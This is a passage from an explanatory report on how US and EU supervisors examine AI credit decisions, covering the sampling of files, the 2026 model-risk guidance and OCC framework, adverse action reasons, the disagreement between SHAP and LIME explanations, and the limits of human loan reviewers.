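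The calculation also assumes that examiners recognise an error when they see one. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching one in 200 files falls from 18% to about 10%, and they would need to read about 5,990 files for a 95% chance of catching one. Even an examiner who read all million files would miss some errors, such as the phone company's false report, because the proof is outside the bank.

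Errors may also fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose 10,000 of the million applicants have recently changed their surname, and the credit bureau matches some of them to other people's records. If the bank wrongly refuses 10% of this group and makes no other mistakes, it makes 1,000 errors, as before. A random sample of 200 from all applicants still has only an 18% chance of including any of these errors. The sample contains two people from the group on average, so even if one of them was wrongly refused, the error will probably look like an isolated case.

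An examiner who suspects the problem and samples only people with new surnames needs 29 files for a 95% chance of including an error, compared with 2,995 files from the whole population. Without that suspicion, the examiner could list 20 groups that might have trouble and draw 29 files from each, or 580 in all. But this helps only if someone thinks to include people with new surnames on the list.

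OCC examiners often choose files by judgment, looking where they expect trouble and considering customer complaints, among other things. The OCC warns them not to use such a sample to estimate an error rate for the whole population, because the files were not chosen at random. Examiners can still draw a random sample from within a group and reach a conclusion about that group. Neither approach helps people much if they never complain and nobody thinks to look for them.

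However, one error can reveal a wider problem. The OCC tells examiners to look for the root cause of a deficiency. Once they have identified the deficiency and its likely cause, the OCC expects the bank to work out how far the problem extends. If an examiner traced one refusal to a surname mix-up, the bank could search its records for other refusals with the same cause. A random sample is therefore more useful for starting an investigation than for proving that a system works.

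### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Examiners have to judge an AI system mainly by the bank's procedures, so what they can demand of those procedures matters. For 15 years they relied on SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

Its best-known idea is "effective challenge", which means that objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. The agencies kept the idea in the current text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The challengers need enough expertise to find a flaw, independence to admit it, and standing in the bank to have it fixed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, effective challenge is meant to give information and authority to the same people. They are separated when the head of lending can ignore a validator who has found a flaw, or when a director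 with the authority to have it fixed never learns of it.

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and advances in modelling. The agencies wanted banks to match their efforts to each model's risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

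The agencies used a footnote to exclude generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's existing risk management and governance should instead guide its controls on these systems. The guidance still covers predictive AI, so it would apply to the model that produced the 7.2% estimate.

It is less clear whether this applies to the rule that turned the estimate into a refusal. The agencies exclude fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, much as the OCC's old booklet did. A bank could argue that "refuse above 7%" is such a rule, and an examiner could reply that the credit committee chose 7% by studying past defaults. The question matters because the outcome of the woman's case depended on where the bank set the cut-off.

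The largest change is that an examiner who finds a weak validation can no longer criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance. According to the agencies, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The agencies changed their wording to match. In 2011, they wrote that banks "should consider risk from individual models and in the aggregate", and in 2026 that "sound practice involves assessing model risk both individually and in aggregate". The advice is almost identical, but the later sentence only describes what a well-run bank does. International banks also have to consider other supervisors' texts on model risk, such as the PRA's SS1/23 and Canada's Guideline E-23.

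The agencies said in April that they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. The request would invite comments but set no rules. It was still a plan in June, when CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described the examinations. Late in the year, the FDIC published a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe use of new technology from well-controlled experiments.

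### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC returned to generative AI and agents on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. American federal agencies now use this term for everything they used to call AI, including a chatbot that tells customers a branch's opening hours, though elsewhere it usually means AI far more capable than any human. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) traces the change in terminology to Executive Order 14434, published in October, and notes that the OCC prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI".

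The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. National Law Review describes them roughly as follows.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank has authorised the system to take |
| Risk | What would happen if an output or action were wrong |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it |
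| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair a failure while critical services continue |
| Assurance | Whether tests, records and independent reviews show that the controls still work |

The purpose pillar may be the most useful to an examiner who can't follow a system's inner workings. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* that a bank may write down what an agent can do, which data it can use and when it must stop and ask a person. The OCC suggests making these limits testable. If the agent exceeds them, examiners may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

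Suppose a bank permits an agent to answer questions about accounts but not to refund fees. An examiner could search the agent's log for refunds without understanding the language model that produced them. This works only if the log is complete. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* includes records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions in its list of things a bank should consider.

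This would bring examiners closer to what a system does than the model guidance does. The OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose answers vary or whose supplier keeps changing it. It warns that an agent can do harm while running without technical faults, so a dashboard that shows only whether the software is working will miss the harm.

Examiners can sort uses of AI into four tiers to decide how closely to look at each. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for the sorting: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the system came from), but not technical sophistication.

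Tier 1 is for critical uses, including real-time credit decisions. Tier 2 includes AI that assists an underwriter and agents that initiate contact with customers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as the lowest risk, with a person in control and no customer or financial data exposed. The £8,000 refusal would belong in Tier 1 if software made the decision in real time.

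The tiers are illustrative. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the OCC requires no particular formula for scoring a use and no fixed controls for any tier. Two examiners could therefore put the same system in different tiers, or agree on the tier but ask for different controls.

The November framework and the April guidance also fit together awkwardly. The OCC describes the framework as "more applicable to generative and agentic SI" and leaves other models to the guidance. A conventional credit model, which may refuse thousands of people a day, would fall mainly under the older approach, which concentrates on development, validation and monitoring. Examiners could question a new chatbot's individual actions more closely at the same bank, although it affects customers much less.

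Examiners had begun asking some of these questions before November. In June, CNA reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had kill switches. One source said that AI came up in every bank examination. By October, examiners were asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents and shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources because examinations are confidential. They suggest that examiners want to know more about AI decisions, at least those involving agents.

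### Flexible guidance, or authority without a standard?

The framework adds no enforceable standards. Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves or to treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to Mayer Brown, most of its language is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

Supporters of this approach can point to how fast the technology changes. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, but detailed rules for generative AI written two years ago would barely cover agents that start payments. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to revise it. Fixed requirements can also encourage banks to produce the right paperwork without learning much about their systems.

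The American Bankers Association asked for something similar in 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers policy recommendations for proposed AI ‘action plan’* (2025) reports that the association wanted agencies to set clear objectives and let banks choose how to meet them, and wanted examiners to look at a model's inputs, outputs and outcomes instead of details such as a language model's code. Banks have an interest in lighter supervision, but the association is right about code. Few examiners could tell from a large language model's code why it gave a customer the wrong interest rate, but they could check the rate itself.

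The association asked for clear objectives as well as freedom, but so far banks have received more of the freedom. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece on the April guidance, criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents themselves. Examiners similarly have many sensible questions to ask but no set standard for judging the answers.

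This matters most before anything has gone wrong. The Australian firm that kept using a "black box" credit model was missing documents and had no proper monitoring, but described the model as stable in its own report. Under the 2011 guidance, an American examiner could have cited each of those gaps as a departure from the agencies' expectations. Today the examiner would need to show that the bank had broken a law or that the gaps amounted to an unsafe or unsound practice. That might be possible, but it is harder to argue when the model has not yet lost any money.

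Other changes could make it harder still. In 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed raising the bar for issuing matters requiring attention, according to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*. Job cuts and retirements had also reduced the number of experienced examiners, according to the same article. In late 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the three agencies to reverse policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. She argued that the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats, according to FedScoop.

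Examiners still have some standards to apply, because the OCC makes clear that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. If a chatbot misstates a fee, or a lender can't give a refused applicant the reasons the law requires, the examiner can rely on consumer law and doesn't need the framework. The lack of a standard is a bigger problem for internal controls, such as how many of an agent's actions a bank should review or how quickly it must be able to stop one.

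Guidance can also influence banks without binding them. Within weeks of the OCC's November bulletin, several law firms were advising clients to prepare for it. Steptoe suggests that banks have evidence ready to show how they approve, test and monitor their most consequential systems, and Mayer Brown proposes contract terms that match the framework's components. Law firms benefit from making such documents sound important, but a bank that expects questions from an examiner has reason to prepare answers. If the answers are poor but the bank has broken no law, the examiner may have to rely on persuasion.

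## Can the firm say why the system decided as it did?

American examiners can still rely on consumer laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which gives refused applicants a right to the reasons. In the EU, data protection law gives people a similar right when a computer makes an important decision about them. These duties apply to each decision, so a firm can't meet them by showing that it validated the model and followed its own policy.

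A lender can nearly always give a reason for refusing credit. Showing that the reason is the right one is harder, because the usual techniques for explaining a model's decisions can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### What the law asks for

American lenders give their reasons for refusing credit in a letter called an adverse action notice. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It cannot just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards, according to Regulation B as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum.

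The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for that regulation. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't omit a principal reason because it sounds odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to list the age of the car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

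The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the £8,000 loan example, the woman's letter mentioned only "payment history", which would probably satisfy American law. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would require the lender to tell her that it had used a credit report, so she would at least know to check it.

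The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with complex algorithms. A legal commentary on JD Supra took it to mean that lenders must understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, even when another company supplied the model. In the second, the CFPB (2023) concluded that a lender using AI could not tick reasons on the agency's sample form if they were not the real ones.

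The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed the agency's explanation of how the duty applies to AI, but the duty itself remains in the Act, the regulation and the official interpretation. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warned lenders that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. According to Legal 500, the OCC's November 2026 framework rates a system's explainability by whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal obligations such as adverse action notices.

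In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In the leading case, a phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because she had failed an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and an Austrian court found that it had not told her enough.

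The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2025. It had already held, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

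A company that claims its explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny customers access because a trade secret is involved. An authority may therefore learn why a system reached its result even if the customer doesn't.

The kind of explanation the Court suggested might have rescued the £8,000 loan. The bank could have written: "With the missed phone bill, we estimated a 7.2% risk of default. Without it, the estimate would have been 4.1% and we would have lent." The woman would have recognised the bill and known that she had paid it. (The ruling doesn't bind British courts, and even in the EU the Court only said that such information could be appropriate.)

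### How a lender divides up a score

On a traditional scorecard, each fact about the applicant earns a number of points, so staff can see where she lost them. In more complex models, the effect of one fact can depend on another. A short credit history might matter a lot for someone with large card debts but little for someone without them. The lender then needs a way to divide the result among the inputs, which data scientists call features.

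Many lenders use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to explain their systems' decisions. SHAP, a popular version of the method, was one of the two explanation techniques that British firms used most in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, according to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025).

The calculation starts with a reference group of other applicants. Let *v*(*S*) be the average prediction when the model gets the applicant's real values for a set of features *S* and the reference group's values for everything else. With *n* features in the full set *N*, the contribution of feature *j* is

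φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features in *N* that leaves out *j*. This amounts to revealing the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the prediction moves when feature *j* appears. The contribution is the average of those movements.

An invented lender looks only at income and credit history and refuses anyone whose predicted default risk is above 0.35. Its model gives one applicant a risk of 0.60. With all applicants as the reference group, the model's average prediction is 0.30 when it uses neither of her features, 0.40 when it uses only her income, and 0.36 when it uses only her credit history.

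If the lender reveals her income first, the prediction rises by 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.40. If it reveals her income second, the prediction rises by 0.24, from 0.36 to 0.60. Income therefore contributes 0.17, the average of 0.10 and 0.24. The same steps for credit history give 0.13, the average of 0.06 and 0.20. Together they account for the whole gap of 0.30 between her prediction and the average applicant's, and the lender tells her that her income was the main reason.

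Now suppose the lender compares her only with applicants who barely passed.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither feature known | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Risk with only income known | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Risk with only credit history known | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Risk with both known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Contribution of income | 0.17 | 0.10 |
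| Contribution of credit history | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Main reason | Income | Credit history |

Most of the people who barely passed also have low incomes, so her income hardly sets her apart from them, but they have better credit histories. Changing the comparison therefore makes her credit history the main reason for the refusal, even though the applicant, the model and the decision are the same as before.

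American law allows either comparison. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. A notice would list both features of a two-feature model anyway, but when a model has thirty features and the notice has room for four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine whether a reason appears.

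### How often the reasons change

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured this effect. They simulated credit records so they knew each applicant's true risk of default, trained a model of many small decision trees, and refused the riskiest fifth of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals in each of five runs by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had barely passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random, and in the other they chose those the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

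The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the model's estimates with the true risks and kept the comparison group the same, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. The 32% figure could be higher or lower with real credit files, but a lender could have a very accurate model and still be unsure which reason to give in the letter.

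The paper describes one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. This person had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The randomly drawn group was also using 53% on average, so missed payments came out as the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but that group was using only 27% of its limits, so card borrowing came out as the main reason. Both factors raised the applicant's risk in the simulation, so neither reason would have been false. But an applicant who reads "missed payments" may wait a few years, while one who reads "card borrowing" may start paying off the balance.

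Lenders can also choose a different technique, LIME, which makes small changes to the applicant's details, records how the predictions change and fits a simple model to the pattern. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME with SHAP on credit data. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means identical order. LIME's most important feature, whether the borrower owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. Eight features are too few to measure the correlation precisely, and these rankings describe the model as a whole, not individual refusals. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which uses a German credit dataset, LIME shared only six top features with several versions of SHAP.

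The choice of model can also affect the explanation. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) applies SHAP to several models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept roughly the same rank from model to model, while the ranks of those in the middle varied. This suggests that the first reason in a notice would be fairly stable across models, but the third or fourth may depend on which one the lender chose.

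Testing the competing explanations may not show a lender which is most accurate, because the tests can disagree. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved, and they have several tests for this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

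An explanation of a model's decision can pass one test and fail another. Suppose an applicant has a missed bill and a card at its limit, and either would be enough for a refusal. The lender's explanation lists only the missed bill. A test called sufficiency keeps the features in the explanation, removes the rest and checks whether the model still gives the same result. The explanation passes because the missed bill alone is enough for a refusal. A test called comprehensiveness removes the features in the explanation and checks whether the result changes. The explanation fails because the model still refuses the applicant based on the card.

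Shanklin and colleagues expect this sort of disagreement because a general demand for accuracy doesn't specify what the explanation should be accurate about. They want lenders to justify their choices by the purpose of the explanation. When they examined an American bank's proposed method for selecting reasons, they found that the rules and purpose of adverse action notices supported some of the bank's choices but didn't settle others.

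That approach seems workable for examiners too. They can ask why the bank chose its comparison group and whether it uses the same one for everybody, though they can't demand the one true explanation. A bank that chose the group case by case could keep an embarrassing factor out of its letters without writing anything false.

An accurate reason may also be of no use to the applicant. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) uses data on American home equity loans to test explanations that list up to four top features. With one simple model, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME ones named nothing that the applicant could change to get a different result. The paper proposes a method that lists only features the applicant could change to that effect. This would help applicants decide what to do next, but an American lender couldn't rely on it alone, because the lender has to disclose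 the principal reason even if the applicant can't change it.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can give reasons for its decision in prose, which is usually easier to read than a list of contributions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn against assuming that these reasons are accurate. Newer "reasoning" models write intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can look like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The explanation is also generated text, and ordinary text generation does not check it against the calculation behind the decision. A firm may also get different reasons if it asks twice.

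How much this matters depends on what the model does. The bank in the loan example used generative AI only to phrase the refusal letter. The credit model produced the list of reasons, so compliance staff could compare the letter with that list and catch a mistake. If a language model had read the woman's bank statements and recommended a refusal because of "irregular income", the bank would have no such list to compare the letter with.

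The bank could still test that reason by changing the statements and running the case again. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 60 of 100 runs with the real statements, and in 58 of 100 with statements that show the same total income in equal monthly amounts. Chance could easily produce a difference of two, so the test would give the bank no good evidence that irregular income mattered. If refusals fell to 15, the bank could say with some confidence that irregular income mattered, but not that it was the main reason. The test takes 200 runs to check one reason for one applicant.

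Some researchers study the model's internal workings instead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers partly traced the steps between a particular prompt and the response from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. This could eventually provide better evidence than the model's own account, but a partial trace of one response still falls far short of a reason that a bank could put in a letter.

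### What banks and supervisors mean by an explanation

Even a perfect account of the model might not satisfy a supervisor. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues held 13 interviews with 21 people at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. They asked about consumer credit, credit risk and money-laundering checks, and about which of ten kinds of information mattered for supervision.

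The supervisors wanted all ten in every case. Three of the banks' five sets of answers left out the reasons for a particular outcome. One bank thought only four of the ten mattered to supervisors for its anti-money-laundering system.

Kuiper and colleagues concluded that bankers and supervisors meant different things by explainability. Bankers mostly thought of the model and of tools such as SHAP. Supervisors also wanted to know about everything around the model, including who was accountable for it and how the bank trained the people who explain its results. The study was small, most of the credit models in it were simple, and the researchers suspected that some of the bankers knew less about the regulations than the supervisors.

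In the loan example, an explanation of the model would correctly show that a missed bill raised the estimate to 7.2%, but not how the false record reached the bank or why the credit committee set the limit at 7%. Techniques such as SHAP treat the applicant's data as correct, so they can't find the mistake that decided her case.

One of the Dutch banks used a model that marked mortgage applications with traffic-light colours. The bank withheld details of how the model worked from the employees who used it, because it did not want anyone to game the model. That is a sensible precaution against fraud, but it leaves those employees with little basis for disagreeing with a red light.

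The supervisors had no fixed definition of an adequate explanation for anti-money-laundering systems and judged each system separately. Kuiper and colleagues suspected that banks held back from complex models because they did not know what supervisors would accept, while supervisors waited to see real systems before deciding that.

Four years later, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities had published guidelines on model risk, and that many of these guidelines did not mention explainability. The guidelines still required boards to understand models and validators to judge whether a model's design was sound, which is difficult if nobody can explain the model. A lack of explainability also tends to raise a model's risk rating, so the demand for explanations is greatest for the models that firms are least able to explain.

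They propose a limited exception. Supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of their explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and be ready to stop using it quickly. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict it to certain types of risk or set a stricter minimum on its results.

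The proposal makes good sense for detecting fraud, where a firm soon learns whether the model was right. It works less well for refusing loans. Even if a supervisor relaxes its own expectations of a bank, it can't waive the applicant's legal right to reasons. The bank would also struggle to prove that the model performs better on refused applicants, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

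### Would a simpler model solve the problem?

Some researchers would skip the explanation techniques and use a model that people can read. This could be a short decision tree, or an additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require such models for critical decisions, or at least make developers show how much better a complex model performs.

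If a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, a lender loses no accuracy by using it. In a 2023 report cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute said that complex models are not always more accurate. In the Dutch interviews, AI did not seem to improve credit risk models enough to justify the effort of getting supervisors' approval. The Australian firm with the "black box" credit model went back to a simpler one that it could explain.

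However, one Dutch bank had fewer defaults after it added an AI model to its traditional system for consumer loans. The new model also used customers' transactions, though, so the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than the more advanced method.

Sudjianto and Burakov show how a simple method can go wrong. In their simulated data, a young credit file could raise or lower the risk of default, depending on how much of the available credit the person was using. The traditional approach gives all files in the same age band the same value. Where the file's age made a material difference, this value correctly showed whether it raised or lowered the risk only 28% of the time. The researchers built this effect into the data, so the result doesn't show how common such effects are in real lending. Developers who know about an effect like this can add it to a readable model, but a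 complex model may find effects that nobody has thought of.

A lender can compare a readable model with a complex one on the same past loans without settling the general argument. If the two perform about equally well, the lender will have trouble justifying the complex model to an examiner, or to an applicant who wants a proper reason for the decision.

Even with a readable model, the lender must choose a comparison group. On an additive scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points for that factor and the group's average. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. If all applicants average 50 and 55, she falls short by 30 and 25, and income is the main reason for her low score. If applicants who barely passed average 35 and 52, she falls short by 15 and 22, and credit history is the main reason. But anyone at the bank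 can follow this calculation, and an examiner can repeat it by hand.

Generative AI is different because no readable model can do the same job. A lender can use several simple methods to estimate default from twenty numbers, but it has no simple method for answering whatever question a customer might type. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow about seven rules at once, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A customer's message also has no fixed list of features that a developer could assign points to.

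A bank can limit the language model's part in the decision. The model could extract figures such as income and rent from an applicant's documents, and the bank could then use a readable scorecard to make the decision. Staff could explain the decision and check each figure against its source document. If they skipped that check and the model had misread the applicant's income, the bank could fully explain a refusal that was based on the wrong figure.

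## Can a human reviewer change or stop the decision?

A correct explanation helps a refused applicant only if someone at the bank can still change the decision. Firms often promise that someone can, but this may mean that a person approves every decision before it takes effect, reviews only the cases the system refers, or monitors the system and can switch it off.

| Arrangement | Information the person needs | Time the person needs | Authority the person needs |
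|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | The case file and the grounds for the recommendation | Enough to form a view before each decision takes effect | To reject a recommendation without asking anyone |
| Reviewing exceptions | The same, for the cases that the system refers | Enough for each referred case while the customer waits | To decide referred cases and call in others |
| Monitoring with an off switch | Live figures on what the system is doing, and a clear idea of what is normal | Enough to notice a fault and stop it before it does serious harm | To stop the system at once, even if the firm loses business |

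Steptoe notes that under the OCC's November framework, examiners may consider whether reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Reviewers who must approve every decision tend to run short of time. Reviewing only exceptions fails when the system is wrong but has high confidence, as with the £8,000 loan.

Monitoring can miss errors that are rare and scattered. If a lender refuses 20% of 10,000 applicants a day, chance alone will typically move the daily refusal rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Ten extra wrongful refusals would raise it by 0.1 points, so a manager watching the rate would have no reason to look further.

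### Twenty-five seconds each

Suppose a lender's system makes 10,000 recommendations a day and ten reviewers have to approve them, each working seven hours. Together they have

10 × 7 × 3,600 = 252,000 seconds,

or about 25 seconds for each recommendation, with no breaks and no phone calls. In that time a reviewer could read the score and the listed reasons, but could hardly check a bank statement.

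For comparison, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers hold an online meeting of about 30 minutes before deciding on an AI system's recommendation. At that pace, the ten reviewers could handle 140 cases a day, and handling all 10,000 would take more than 700 reviewers.

Reviewing only exceptions gives reviewers more time for each case. If the system refers 5% of cases, they have 500 a day and more than eight minutes for each. But nobody looks at the other 9,500, so the lender relies on the referral rule to find the mistakes. If 100 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the lender refers cases at random, the reviewers will see about five of the errors. A rule that refers cases near the cut-off may do much better, because a small mistake can change the result there. It will still miss a large mistake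 that puts an applicant well past the cut-off.

### Do reviewers improve the decisions?

More time helps only if reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose again that 100 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers check all 10,000 and correct half of the errors. If they also overturn just 1% of the 9,900 correct recommendations, they add 99 errors while removing 50, leaving the lender with more errors than it would have had without the review.

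In general, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

This becomes harder as the system gets more accurate. With *p* = 1% and *c* = 50%, reviewers can spoil only about one correct recommendation in 200 before they introduce more errors than they correct. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a lender may accept several unnecessary referrals to avoid one ruinous loan.

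Experiments suggest that people often fall short of this standard. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions about criminal defendants than those who did not, but were less accurate than the algorithm alone, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges. In another laboratory study in the review, people changed their predictions after receiving algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases.

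A randomised experiment in car lending produced similar results (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025, *Rise of the Machines*). Algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People and machines did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The experiment compared people with an algorithm, so it doesn't show what a person working with the algorithm could add.

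Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers at the Chinese lender approved in 2024, and compared the profit on each with an estimate of what the AI's recommended terms would have earned. The officers' decisions earned 13,153 yuan per loan on average, against an estimated 12,109 for the AI's. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

The officers did best when they used information that the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help repay his father's debt. Their contribution fell by about one percentage point of the amount lent when they came from the same town as the borrower, and fell slightly during the busiest hours of the day, when fatigue may have set in. In July 2024, the lender began to judge officers explicitly on defaults as well as on the number of loans. After that, the officers' local knowledge added more to profits, but fatigue and distrust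 of the AI did more damage.

The average gain is uncertain because nobody could observe what would have happened under the loan terms the AI recommended. Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under those terms. The officers also approved larger loans than the AI recommended, which accounts for most of the difference in profit. The AI had recommended rejecting about 61% of the loans in the sample, so the officers were not simply following its advice.

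Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, found clearer benefits in a field experiment where evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and worked with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the size of the benefit varied with these conditions.

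Lu said in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the gains came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's rationale hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it helped them choose the right cases, especially when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

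In a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) also found that reviewers did better when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. Reading all of this takes time, so a lender that gives its reviewers 25 seconds is unlikely to see the same benefit.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Reviewers may also stop paying attention, and this problem can grow as the AI improves. In the model set out in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is usually right, so a very good system could produce worse joint results than a mediocre one that keeps its users alert. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. According to the summary in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), recruiters who trusted a high-performing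 AI too much screened CVs less well. The experiment did not test underwriters, but they seem to have much the same incentive to stop checking.

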